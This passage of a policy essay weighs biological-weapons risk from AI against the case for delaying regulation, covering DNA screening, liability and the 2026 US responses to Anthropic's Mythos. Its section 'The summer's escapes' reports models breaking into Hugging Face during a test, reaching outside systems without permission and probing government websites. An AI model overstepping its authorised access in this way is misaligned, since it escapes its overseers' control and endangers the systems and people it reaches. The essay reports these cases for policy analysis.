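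OpenAI's framework has a level above "High", called "Critical". According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its first model to reach that level for cybersecurity. Researchers can test hacking ability almost directly by letting a model attack a computer system built for the purpose. No comparable test exists for an epidemic, so rating a model's biological risk will probably always depend more on judgement than rating its cyber risk. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model in December 2026, is well over a year newer than any OpenAI model in Active Site's trial, and no published laboratory trial of that size has tested it.

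The meaning of a test result also depends on whether the model's safeguards were active. Active Site tested models without their classifiers, which is the right way to measure how much a model could help someone who stole it, or how much a similar open-weight model could help anyone. The results may overstate how much help a member of the public could get from the same model through a company's website. People who claim that AI can help with biological weapons should specify which of these situations they mean.

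### What counts as demonstrated

Some claims about AI and biology have much stronger evidence than others. Different groups of researchers, using different tests, have repeatedly shown that leading models answer practical laboratory questions as well as experts do, and that novices with AI do much better on such questions than novices with a search engine. The tests covered harmless or general material, but this knowledge overlaps with what an attacker would need.

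For physical work, the best available trial demonstrated much less. Models from mid-2025 seem to have helped beginners get further, but the trial did not show that the models helped them finish. Nor does it show that AI is harmless, because so few people finished and the models have changed so much since. The reanalysis gives good reason to expect more uplift from current models, but a new trial could prove that expectation wrong.

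No public study has shown that AI enabled someone to build a biological weapon they could not have built otherwise, and no ethical study could. Requiring such proof would mean waiting for an attack, or for the police to stop one. Evidence of real use may come somewhat earlier. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The scientists' intentions are unclear, and the cases cannot show what they would have achieved without Claude. But because the users were scientists, the cases are a reason to worry about trained people, even though most large trials have studied novices.

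Turning a measured uplift into an estimate of risk requires several guesses. Turner (2026), who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, examines the gap between the two in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. In its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google used case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement to estimate how much harm a model might add, and called the estimates highly uncertain because there is so little history to draw on. Better laboratory trials would reduce uncertainty about what a person can do with a model's help, but not about how many people would try.

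## The bioweapon objection and the replies to it

Dean Ball argues for waiting because so little is known about the form powerful AI will take. Biology is the hardest case for that argument, as Ball more or less admits. Replying to a congressman in the comments on Hyperdimensional, he wrote that he was sceptical of existential risk in general but could imagine an AI designing a weapon that wiped out humanity. He added that strong biosecurity, which he favoured anyway, would help against this. Supporters of early regulation think that if he can imagine such a weapon, he should also accept more rules for AI developers.

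### Five claims

The objection supports early rules only if all of these are true:

1. AI can materially help someone carry out a biological attack.
2. The harm would be fast, vast and irreversible.
3. People understand the danger well enough to write a rule that fits it.
4. Laws and defences take years to build, so a government that starts after a clear warning may finish too late.
5. The threat of lawsuits cannot deter a company from risking a loss far larger than the company is worth.

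If the harm were small or slow, a government could correct its mistake afterwards. If a government could pass and enforce a good law within a week, it could wait for a clear warning. If fear of lawsuits made companies careful enough, nobody would need an advance rule. In the earlier example with no chance of repair, a rule with a 90 percent chance of fitting was worth passing at once if the harm had more than about a 13 percent chance of coming first. For a rule with a 40 percent chance of fitting, that threshold was 80 percent.

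The claim about AI's help is the least settled. Novices with AI do much better on written questions about laboratory work, but the largest laboratory trial did not show that AI helped them finish the work itself. Even people who want action describe the evidence cautiously. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped organise, calls the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed", but says there is a real possibility that the knowledge barriers that have held back attackers will erode. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, along with biologists, DNA manufacturers, Ball and Sayash Kapoor.

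AI companies have an interest in shifting lawmakers' attention from AI to DNA suppliers. The manufacturers who signed stand to gain if less careful rivals also have to screen their orders. Kapoor has neither interest, and he has spent years arguing that people exaggerate what AI can do, so his signature is better evidence than theirs.

The scale of the harm depends on the weapon. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. A contagious pathogen could spread around the world before anyone identified its source, and nobody could recall it. The objection is therefore mainly about pandemics, and a rule based on it should concentrate on contagious pathogens.

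Scientists understand biological attacks fairly well, but Congress has still written a law that fitted the threat badly. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to acquire, engineer or synthesise the smallpox virus without permission. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) explain in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that the law covered any virus with at least 85 percent of the smallpox virus's gene sequence, which arguably included the virus in the smallpox vaccine. DNA manufacturers worried that filling an ordinary order might make them accomplices to a serious felony. In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the federal government, recommended repealing the law.

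The federal policy on research with dangerous pathogens is a more recent example. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation feared the policy's vague wording would confuse people about which studies the government would fund. A good rule is more likely when the danger is well understood, but an estimate of 90 percent may be too optimistic even for biology.

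### Twenty years to regulate DNA orders

The history of synthesis screening strongly supports the claim that laws take years. In 2002 scientists in New York showed they could make a working poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without starting from a live virus. Some suppliers were already checking orders voluntarily. In December 2006 the advisory board recommended that common screening standards be compulsory and that federal funding depend on buying from suppliers that met them.

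In 2007 a group of officials from several agencies recommended voluntary guidance instead. Officials could revise guidance as the science progressed, while a statute would be harder to change and would need a regulator to enforce it. Ball makes a similar argument about AI. The guidance came out in 2010, and the government finished revising it in 2023.

The Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research money in April 2024. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives 26 April 2025 as the planned start of the first stage. Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days. The replacement appeared eighteen months later, on 5 November 2026, and will not apply in full until October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisory board's recommendation.

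*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Most of the 18 were reports, strategies, letters and bills, and none was an act of Congress.

This history gives some support to the case for delay. No publicly known attack in those years used made-to-order DNA, and in 2006 scientists still disagreed about how to define a dangerous sequence. A detailed statute written then might have resembled the smallpox law. But officials took thirteen years to fully revise the guidance for the first time, even though it was supposed to be easy to update.

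Readers of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI, disagreed in the comments on one of its posts about how quickly Congress could act on AI if it wanted to. One estimated four to six years from the start of the process to an enforceable rule. Several committees would have to agree, and a contested bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. Someone then has to fund and staff an agency, which typically spends 12 to 24 months writing a rule and answering public comments before companies can challenge it in court. Another replied that Congress can draft and pass a bill within days in an acute emergency, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the COVID pandemic.

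Both readers have a point, because they were timing different things. Congress can vote quickly to spend money or grant powers, but a technical rule also needs people who can write and enforce it. The emergency laws also followed disasters that everyone could see. Even the first reader's examples of fast regulation took months. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act took about 8 months after Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act was signed 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed, rather than the roughly 15 months the reader counted from the financial crisis.

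### Is laboratory skill the real barrier?

Many sceptics reply that attackers lack laboratory skill more than information, so a chatbot's help changes little. The trial with novices supports this reply, since hardly anyone in either group completed the central tasks. If laboratory skill remains a major barrier, a rule on AI models would impose costs and prevent very few attacks.

The barrier may not stay high. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the errors that misled the trial's participants, and people with biological training have already overcome part of the barrier without AI. A legislature also has to consider the models that will exist when its rule takes effect. If that takes two years, hardly anyone will still be using the models tested today.

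A sceptic can answer that if models do erode the barrier, new trials will show it, and governments can act then. This would be a good plan if trials were quick, but the existing one tested models that were out of date by the time its results appeared. A government that relies on trials for warning should fund them continuously, because otherwise the results will probably be out of date again. It should also test trained biologists as well as beginners, and decide beforehand which result would make it act.

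### DNA suppliers and public health as control points

Another reply accepts the danger but puts the controls on the supply of genetic material rather than on AI models. An attacker may get information from a closed model, an open one or a textbook, but in many cases still has to obtain genetic material. The signatories of FAI's letter argue that the case for screening it does not depend on any particular view of AI, which is presumably why Ball, Kapoor and the heads of the AI companies could all sign the letter. Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) cited the letter less than three weeks later when he wrote to the White House science office about AI and synthetic DNA.

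The current American rule is the White House policy of November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which also works on biological threats, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, check orders with software that the federal standards agency NIST has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, will have to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised.

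A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and become ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. This is much stronger than the voluntary system, but it has several gaps:

- **Private buyers.** The policy binds only people who take federal research money. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.
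- **Older machines.** The rules for benchtop synthesisers apply to new ones. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old ones but does not require it.
- **Money.** NIST has to write standards, maintain a list of dangerous sequences and test the screening software, all "subject to the availability of funding".
- **Permanence.** A later president can change or cancel the policy, as Trump did with Biden's.

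Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the private market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* shows that the House bill dates from 31 August and is still with the Committee on Energy and Commerce. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. It wants binding rules from the Commerce Department within a year after that. Even on this hopeful schedule, private buyers would face no federal screening requirement until about 2028. Legislators in California and New York have introduced their own bills.

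Other countries have gaps too. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, though others may screen without saying so. Britain's guidance is voluntary, and New Zealand's bill has stalled. The European Union is considering a law with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue and may adopt it in 2027. China has no national requirement, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI say they follow the industry's standards.

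American rules could still affect foreign suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign companies would have to screen to keep selling to them. They think a rule covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

A determined buyer can also evade screening. Ball, who worked on the rules at the White House, readily admits this, and so do people who have made screening their main cause. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a statement from the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say that technical advances have already forced them to change their strategy. They say screening might one day become less reliable than they had hoped, and they are prepared to give it lower priority if it does. They are starting work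 on other control points, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

Mehta and Hopkins warn that screening rules tied to fixed lists of dangerous sequences may quickly become obsolete as AI tools improve. Screening therefore depends on the future of AI more than its supporters sometimes suggest, though much less than a licence for frontier models does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) argues more broadly that governments lack the enforcement capacity to keep up as technical barriers fall.

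Biologists disagree about how much to expect from it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes three of them on the November policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt, who had warned about AI and pathogens during the SB 1047 debate, also welcomed the policy but thought some of its key wording was vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that there are other ways to obtain a dangerous pathogen. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

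Gronvall's argument is the best version of this reply. A hospital that is ready for a new virus can respond whether an AI, a laboratory accident or a bat caused the outbreak. But hospitals and vaccines help only after people have fallen ill, and screening misses some orders. Safeguards on AI models could therefore still help, though it doesn't follow that they would stop the people who get past everything else.

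### Criminal law and people who are willing to die

Attacking people with a biological weapon is already a crime, so one might ask why AI companies need new duties. Under a 2004 law, even making the smallpox virus without permission carries 25 years to life in prison and a fine of up to $2 million.

The threat of punishment works poorly against someone who expects to die in the attack, or to kill so many people that no court will be functioning. Ball told 80,000 Hours that holding the terrorist liable for the pandemic was no answer, joking that "I look forward to suing them". He concluded that an AI company still has some responsibility to reduce such widely discussed dangers.

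Criminal law can also prevent an attack, because acquiring a weapon is itself a crime and police who know about it can arrest someone before any release. Reports from DNA suppliers and AI companies are therefore valuable. In its letter, FAI also asks suppliers to keep records of orders so that investigators can trace a threat that the first check missed, and argues that people who know this will be less likely to try. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard plan for biological security, likewise treat identifying the attacker as a form of deterrence. This deterrence should work best on governments and on people who want to survive, and worst on the suicidal attackers Ball worries about.

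### Open-weight and foreign models

An American law on AI models would not bind a developer in another country, and no law can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Critics conclude that rules on the leading American companies would burden those companies while an attacker used a foreign model or one already downloaded.

Ball accepts much of this. He told Wiblin that the government cannot reliably stop someone who deliberately trains an open model to help with biological weapons, and that trying would require massive intrusion into private life. He would rather develop cheap safety practices that most developers will willingly adopt, and leave the rest to intelligence agencies and other defences. That may work with responsible companies. But even if most developers adopt these practices, one careless release by another could be enough to make a dangerous ability available everywhere.

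Wiblin described a technical compromise. A developer could train a large model, teach it to refuse dangerous questions about virology, and then train a smaller model only on the large model's answers. The smaller model should never learn the dangerous material, so the developer could publish that model more safely. Ball was interested but unsure whether such methods worked at scale and whether they damaged performance in other ways. He thought the approach more plausible for biology than for hacking.

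Supporters of rules can also reply that delaying attackers' access to dangerous abilities is useful. If closed models gain such an ability first and their safeguards hold, defenders have some months (recently less than a year) to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability. During that time, defenders can use the closed model to improve screening software or design vaccines. They regain this advantage with each generation, because they still have access to better models than attackers do.

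The lead helps only if defenders use it, and governments are slow. According to Wang, the November screening policy will take 340 days to take full effect. A lead of less than a year is therefore barely long enough to put an existing rule into effect, and far too short to design a new one. This weakens the claim that domestic rules on AI would solve the problem, but strengthens the case for preparing other defences before the warning comes.

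### Liability for a pandemic

Wiblin asked Ball whether an AI developer would have to pay if someone used its model to start a pandemic against the developer's wishes. Ball thought it quite possible, but said the answer would depend on many facts.

The outcome would depend largely on the legal standard. Under negligence, a court would ask how carefully the company had tried to prevent misuse and compare its precautions with competitors' and with industry standards. Under strict liability, the company could owe damages however careful it had been. A court might also consider whether the attacker had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, how the attacker made the pathogen, and whether the same help was available from another model or without AI. Ball expected the case to take years and cost millions of dollars.

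Wiblin put the possible damage from a pandemic at tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars. No company could pay that, and Ball explained that this weakens the incentive to be careful, because a company's owners can lose no more than they have invested. Oil tankers raise the same problem, because one spill can do more damage than a tanker company could pay for.

Some invented figures show how large the gap can be. A company is worth $500 billion, a pandemic would cost $20 trillion, and a safeguard lowers the chance of that pandemic by one in 10,000. The safeguard is worth $2 billion to society ($20 trillion ÷ 10,000) but at most $50 million to the company's owners ($500 billion ÷ 10,000). If it costs $200 million, it is worthwhile for society but not for the owners. If a court would hold the company responsible only half the time, the owners' maximum benefit falls to $25 million.

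Ball corrected his own statement that a company in this position has no reason to take any care. He was right to do so, because bankruptcy would still hurt the owners, and a cheap safeguard would be worth buying. But owners will prefer to spend on preventing lawsuits the company could survive. Ball called this the "canonical argument for regulation" and noted that research conflicts on how well liability works here.

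Harsher liability could also do harm. Ball blamed lawsuits in part for the collapse of American vaccine manufacturing in the 1970s. A vaccine maker could be sued for every side effect but received only a small part of the benefit when people stayed healthy. AI companies may be in a similar position if their models bring large benefits that the companies cannot charge for.

Compulsory insurance would be another way to make companies pay for risk in advance. One reader of the AI Futures Project mentioned a proposal for an insurer that the AI companies would jointly own and that would also enforce safety standards. An insurer could not pay for a severe pandemic either, so it would mainly be useful for inspecting companies before anything happened, which is a lot like the supervision that insurance was supposed to replace.

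### Ball's layers

Ball does not expect any single measure to stop a biological attack, and his own plan has several layers. He remembers officials discussing a series of 95 percent solutions during his time in the White House and asking how much risk they could accept.

First, AI companies would build safeguards into their models, study how the models work internally, and decide carefully how a model should respond in different settings. They would also monitor use, with people to review worrying cases and a fast way to contact the police. Ball compares this monitoring to fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, which weighs the purchase, the customer's history, their location and many other factors. A customer who seems suspicious may face an extra identity check instead of a refusal. This approach suits biology because a virologist and an attacker may ask the same question for different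 reasons.

DNA suppliers would do something similar with orders and customers. In case someone gets past them as well, Ball wants constant genetic sequencing to detect a new pathogen early, along with better ventilation and far-UVC lamps, which use a kind of ultraviolet light to disable germs in the air. He suggested that the country might one day pass an indoor clean air act. The last layer is the capacity to design, manufacture and distribute a vaccine quickly. *Deterrence by Resilience* has a similar structure that starts with prevention, followed by detection and attribution, and then response and recovery.

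Several layers of defence can achieve a lot together even when each one is mediocre. If three layers each independently stopped 70 percent of attackers, only 2.7 percent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) would get through all three. Real layers are not independent, since a person skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next. Ventilation and vaccines, unlike safeguards and screening, also limit how far an outbreak spreads instead of preventing the release. Still, defence against a pandemic may be less hopeless than people often assume. Wiblin cited Andrew Snyder-Beattie, an earlier guest on the podcast, for the view that even an extraordinary virus cannot get through a physical barrier such as a good mask.

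The plan's layer for AI companies has a weak point. Ball wants liability to give companies the incentive to put safeguards on models, but he also explains why liability fails when the damage exceeds a company's worth. Insurance, reputation and the fear of bankruptcy will provide some incentive, and the leading developers have so far added biological safeguards without a law requiring them. A developer that was short of money or desperate to catch up would have the least reason to add them. By Ball's own reasoning, an advance rule would add the most to the incentives of such developers.

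### What the exception does to the case for delay

Ball can accept all of this and still oppose most AI regulation. His argument applies to rules that depend on how AI will develop, and DNA screening and clean indoor air hardly depend on that. An exception for biology is therefore consistent with his reason for waiting, and it narrows the case for delay without defeating it.

The exception does rule out the less careful argument that any law on AI is premature because superintelligence is unpredictable. Anyone who grants that one danger is clear enough to act on has to consider each proposed rule separately. Ball seems to accept this. He told Wiblin that belief in catastrophic misuse is enough to justify many of the measures proposed against rogue AI, including some way for outsiders to see what the leading companies are doing about the largest risks.

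The objection supports some rules much more than others:

| Measure | What lawmakers need to know about the future of AI | Does the bioweapon objection support it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening all DNA orders | Little, if an agency keeps the standards up to date | Yes |
| Disease surveillance, clean air and faster vaccines | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Biological tests, safeguards and protection against theft at the largest AI developers | Which companies matter, and roughly what the tests mean | Mostly, if lawmakers review the details often |
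| A ban on publishing the weights of models that fail a biological test | Which result separates a dangerous model from a knowledgeable one | Only partly, because present tests cannot show this reliably |
| A general licence to train or sell frontier models | Which of AI's many dangers matter most, and how the industry will develop | No |

A rule aimed at biology would lose its purpose if the biological danger disappeared. A legislature could then repeal a duty to test whether models help with pathogens, for example. A general licence would remain, because its supporters also have loss of control, cyberattacks and unknown dangers in mind. They may be right about those dangers, but they need separate arguments for them, because the bioweapon objection gets its strength from how much people know about the biological danger, and that knowledge does not carry over to the others.

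A general licence with a high compute threshold would also miss small models trained on biological data, as SB 1047 would have. A law aimed at biology could cover them without imposing the same duties on every large chatbot.

Advocates of delay have reason to worry about who would enforce even the narrow rules. Ball fears that interest groups will take over any body with power over AI companies. Legislators could reduce this risk by giving enforcement of the testing duty to an agency that already works on biological threats or technical standards, and by writing a statute that limits its authority to biology. This seems plausible, since NIST will already be testing DNA screening software under the November policy. A later legislature could still widen the mandate, but it would have to do so openly.

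The exception may also grow, since Ball puts cybersecurity in the same category as biosecurity and other dangers may become well understood as models improve. The case for delay would then apply to fewer rules, as it should if its purpose is to wait for knowledge. Anyone who wants to postpone a particular rule should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn in the meantime. A laboratory trial with trained biologists could teach legislators a good deal about safeguards on AI models within a year or so. But after twenty years of debate about screening DNA orders, it is hard to name anything comparable that Congress still needs to learn before requiring private buyers to use suppliers that screen.

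## 2026: how Washington responded

### Mythos

In 2024 Dean Ball predicted that clear evidence of danger would push the federal government to act on AI. Officials received such evidence in April 2026, though it concerned hacking rather than biology. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. According to CGTN (2026), the company withheld it from the public for that reason but gave some organisations early access. Major companies with access warned that Mythos could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), administration officials then signalled interest in clamping down on AI risks.

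Outsiders could check this evidence. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used a private version of Mythos to find flaws in software and fix them before anyone exploited them. An official who doubted Anthropic's description of its own product could ask either company what it had found. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar who dismisses most warnings about AI as hypothetical, conceded that the cyber risks were "more on the real side". Evidence about biological risks is much harder to check in this way.

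### From a 90-day review to a 30-day one

In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose role under Ball's Action Plan included evaluating frontier models, would test the companies' models before release.

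The White House was also drafting a broader order. The original draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before its release, while technology companies wanted 14. Some officials wanted to go much further, including Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, who called for a system like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which a developer would have to prove a model safe before releasing it. People close to Silicon Valley pushed back, and the White House withdrew the order just as it seemed about to announce it.

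On 2 June President Trump signed a lighter version of the order, which made the review voluntary and limited it to 30 days (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). The draft had allowed 90 days, and the companies had wanted 14. Google's head of public affairs, Kent Walker, called the order an "important step forward" for people defending computer systems.

A month may well be enough for that purpose. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think defenders might have needed only a few weeks against Mythos, because they could repair software quickly. A month would help much less against a biological danger, since even the November policy on DNA screening takes most of a year to come fully into force.

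### The June ban

Less than two weeks after Trump signed the voluntary order, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide. It also barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model because it feared similar cyber risks. Officials lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

The ban supports part of Ball's 2024 argument, his claim that a frightened government could take drastic control of the industry. The administration had come to office promising to free AI companies from red tape, yet it cut off access to a leading American model within three months of the model's announcement.

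The episode also showed problems with improvising. The government acted over a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common to many openly available models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe an arbitrary process with contested legal authority and unknown standards, so a company that wanted to comply could not have looked up the requirements. They suspect that passing depended at least as much on a company's relations with the government, which were bad in Anthropic's case, as on safety.

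In June the government had almost no AI rules, and it responded to a scare by shutting things down. People who favour delay often assume that a government without rules will instead leave companies alone until it knows more. A modest law written beforehand could have given officials options between ignoring the danger and banning the model.

### The next danger might be biological

Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect more episodes like Mythos, and list biology first. Mythos became good at hacking because Anthropic had trained it to be good at software engineering. The leading developers also want their models to be good at biological research, and training them for that could likewise give them dangerous skills.

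A biological equivalent of Mythos would be harder to handle. Defenders would need vaccines, protective equipment and ways to detect new pathogens, which they cannot produce in the weeks between a private test and a public release. The government might also learn of the danger late or not at all. In July, when the essay appeared, the federal government had no way to compel a company to disclose that its next model had dangerous biological abilities. An executive who had watched officials shut down Mythos might hesitate to volunteer the information. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call the result "governance by streetlight", in which officials respond to the dangers they happen to hear about and miss any that companies conceal.

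So far, companies have continued to volunteer such information. In December Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about weaknesses they had found in widely used cryptography before telling the public. But both are large companies under close scrutiny, and the Mythos ban had lasted only a couple of weeks. They might have decided differently after a longer ban, and so might a company with less money.

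The essay recommends measures that would be useful whatever the next model can do, including DNA screening, surveillance for new pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment and a larger staff at CAISI. It also endorses Ball and Kevin Frazier's proposal to start with voluntary reviews of models before release. This is consistent with Leicht's earlier view that nobody knew enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively. The essay calls for the government to prepare, but acknowledges that acting too quickly is still the bigger risk in many areas of AI policy.

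Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar concession in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that nobody had known what shape AI's radical effects would take, which "made it difficult to design the right policies". Safety advocates, including his own company, had therefore concentrated on measures that kept options open, such as disclosure laws, limits on chip exports and data about jobs. He now considered these insufficient and argued for more. He expected that one or two more years of progress at the same rate would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", while Congress can take several years to act.

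Ball and Amodei both think uncertainty made early laws hard to write, but Amodei thinks the time for waiting is nearly over. He runs a company that could gain from rules its smaller rivals would struggle to follow, so his change of mind is weaker evidence than a similar change by someone outside the industry would be.

### The summer's escapes

Officials had been frightened by what people might do with Mythos, but over the summer models caused trouble without anyone asking them to. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and reports of other incidents followed. By the end of September, Anthropic had described four cases in which Claude reached outside systems without permission, Google and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, and OpenAI's models had accessed or probed American and Australian government websites. *September 2026 US Tech Policy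 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how public worry shifted from hacking to losing control of AI.

People inside the companies added to this worry. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Later that month, as Lau and colleagues recount, the New York Times reported that staff had told OpenAI's leaders that model tests were poorly supervised, and that the leaders had dismissed the concern to avoid delaying releases. If the report is right, it is direct evidence against relying on a company to be cautious when it is in a hurry.

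Amodei then called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that since roughly the summer AI had been advancing too fast for the work of preventing harm to keep up. He promised outside evaluators inside access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to match the commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay without making similar commitments. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

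Four customers responded with a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI had broken competition law by coordinating a slowdown. In June, Ball had been interested in having the Federal Trade Commission promise not to treat a narrow agreement of this kind as a cartel. But such a promise would not stop private customers from suing, so companies that want to slow down together may need an act of Congress.

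Others wanted governments to impose a slowdown. In July the AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that people could get ready for it. Ball would instead postpone most of the rules until people understand the technology. Delaying superintelligence would give legislators more time to learn, but enforcing the delay would require strict rules soon. Ball's doubts about whether anyone can yet write good rules also apply to these.

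In the Time opinion article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) asked governments to prohibit superintelligence immediately instead of waiting for another warning shot. Speaker Mike Johnson rejected any moratorium on AI development because he thought it would make the United States lose its lead over China. He said companies that wanted to slow down could do so themselves.

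### The bills in Congress

Congress had several proposals to choose from by September. The most detailed came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June, two days after Trump's order. A later version became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July.

The draft follows California's SB 53 closely. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They would have to publish frameworks explaining how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The draft defines a catastrophe with the same figures as California's law, but its penalties are heavier. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, while the draft allows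 up to $1 million per day, so a company that ignored a duty for a month could owe about $30 million.

In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal standards, which state attorneys general could still enforce. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum.

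A three-year limit is much easier to defend than the ten-year moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, because Congress would have to revisit the question soon. But three years is still long if extremely powerful AI might arrive one or two years after June 2026, as Amodei thought. If he is right, states would be unable to respond when they might most want to, and the federal standard would have to be good enough on its own.

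Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems and assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. In a September letter asking congressional leaders for a vote, they said the summer's incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley thought the administration was already doing some of the testing informally, and wanted to make sure it continued.

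Another bill, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch" and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down. Such an order could not disable downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

The Senate proposal with the most powerful backers had no published text. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating it with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters reporting on the proposal's terms. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Federal law would also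 override state AI laws.

SB 1047 centered on a duty of care and limits on releasing dangerous models. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and Ball called the bill premature. In 2026, the Senate Republican leader was discussing a federal version. Ball had written that he would be shocked if frightening new abilities did not change the politics of AI, and in this respect they clearly had.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee and the last entry in the table, was outside the negotiations. She wanted strong federal standards with independent testing.

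| | House bills | Senate proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they cover | Obernolte–Trahan: frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue (June draft). Lieu–Moran: powerful frontier models | Hawley–Blumenthal: advanced AI systems. Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar: the most capable models |
| Who tests | Obernolte–Trahan: developers assess their own models and publish how they do it | Hawley–Blumenthal: the Energy Department. Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar: in dispute. Cantwell: independent testers |
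| Power to stop a model | Lieu–Moran: Homeland Security could order a shutdown | Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar: the government could block a release, subject to a court challenge |
| State laws | Obernolte–Trahan: no state rules on AI development for three years | Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar: federal law would override state AI laws. Cantwell: no override if the federal standard is weak |
| Biological risk | Obernolte–Trahan: part of a general category of catastrophic risk | Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar: one of two threats that Cruz named |

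Cruz said the negotiations were about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, although everything that had alarmed Washington since April involved computers. Perhaps he chose these examples of what a law should prevent because they are easier to explain to colleagues who distrust talk of rogue AI. The choice also fits the bioweapon objection, since a senator can want to prevent an epidemic without being sure what AI will become.

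### Why the talks stalled

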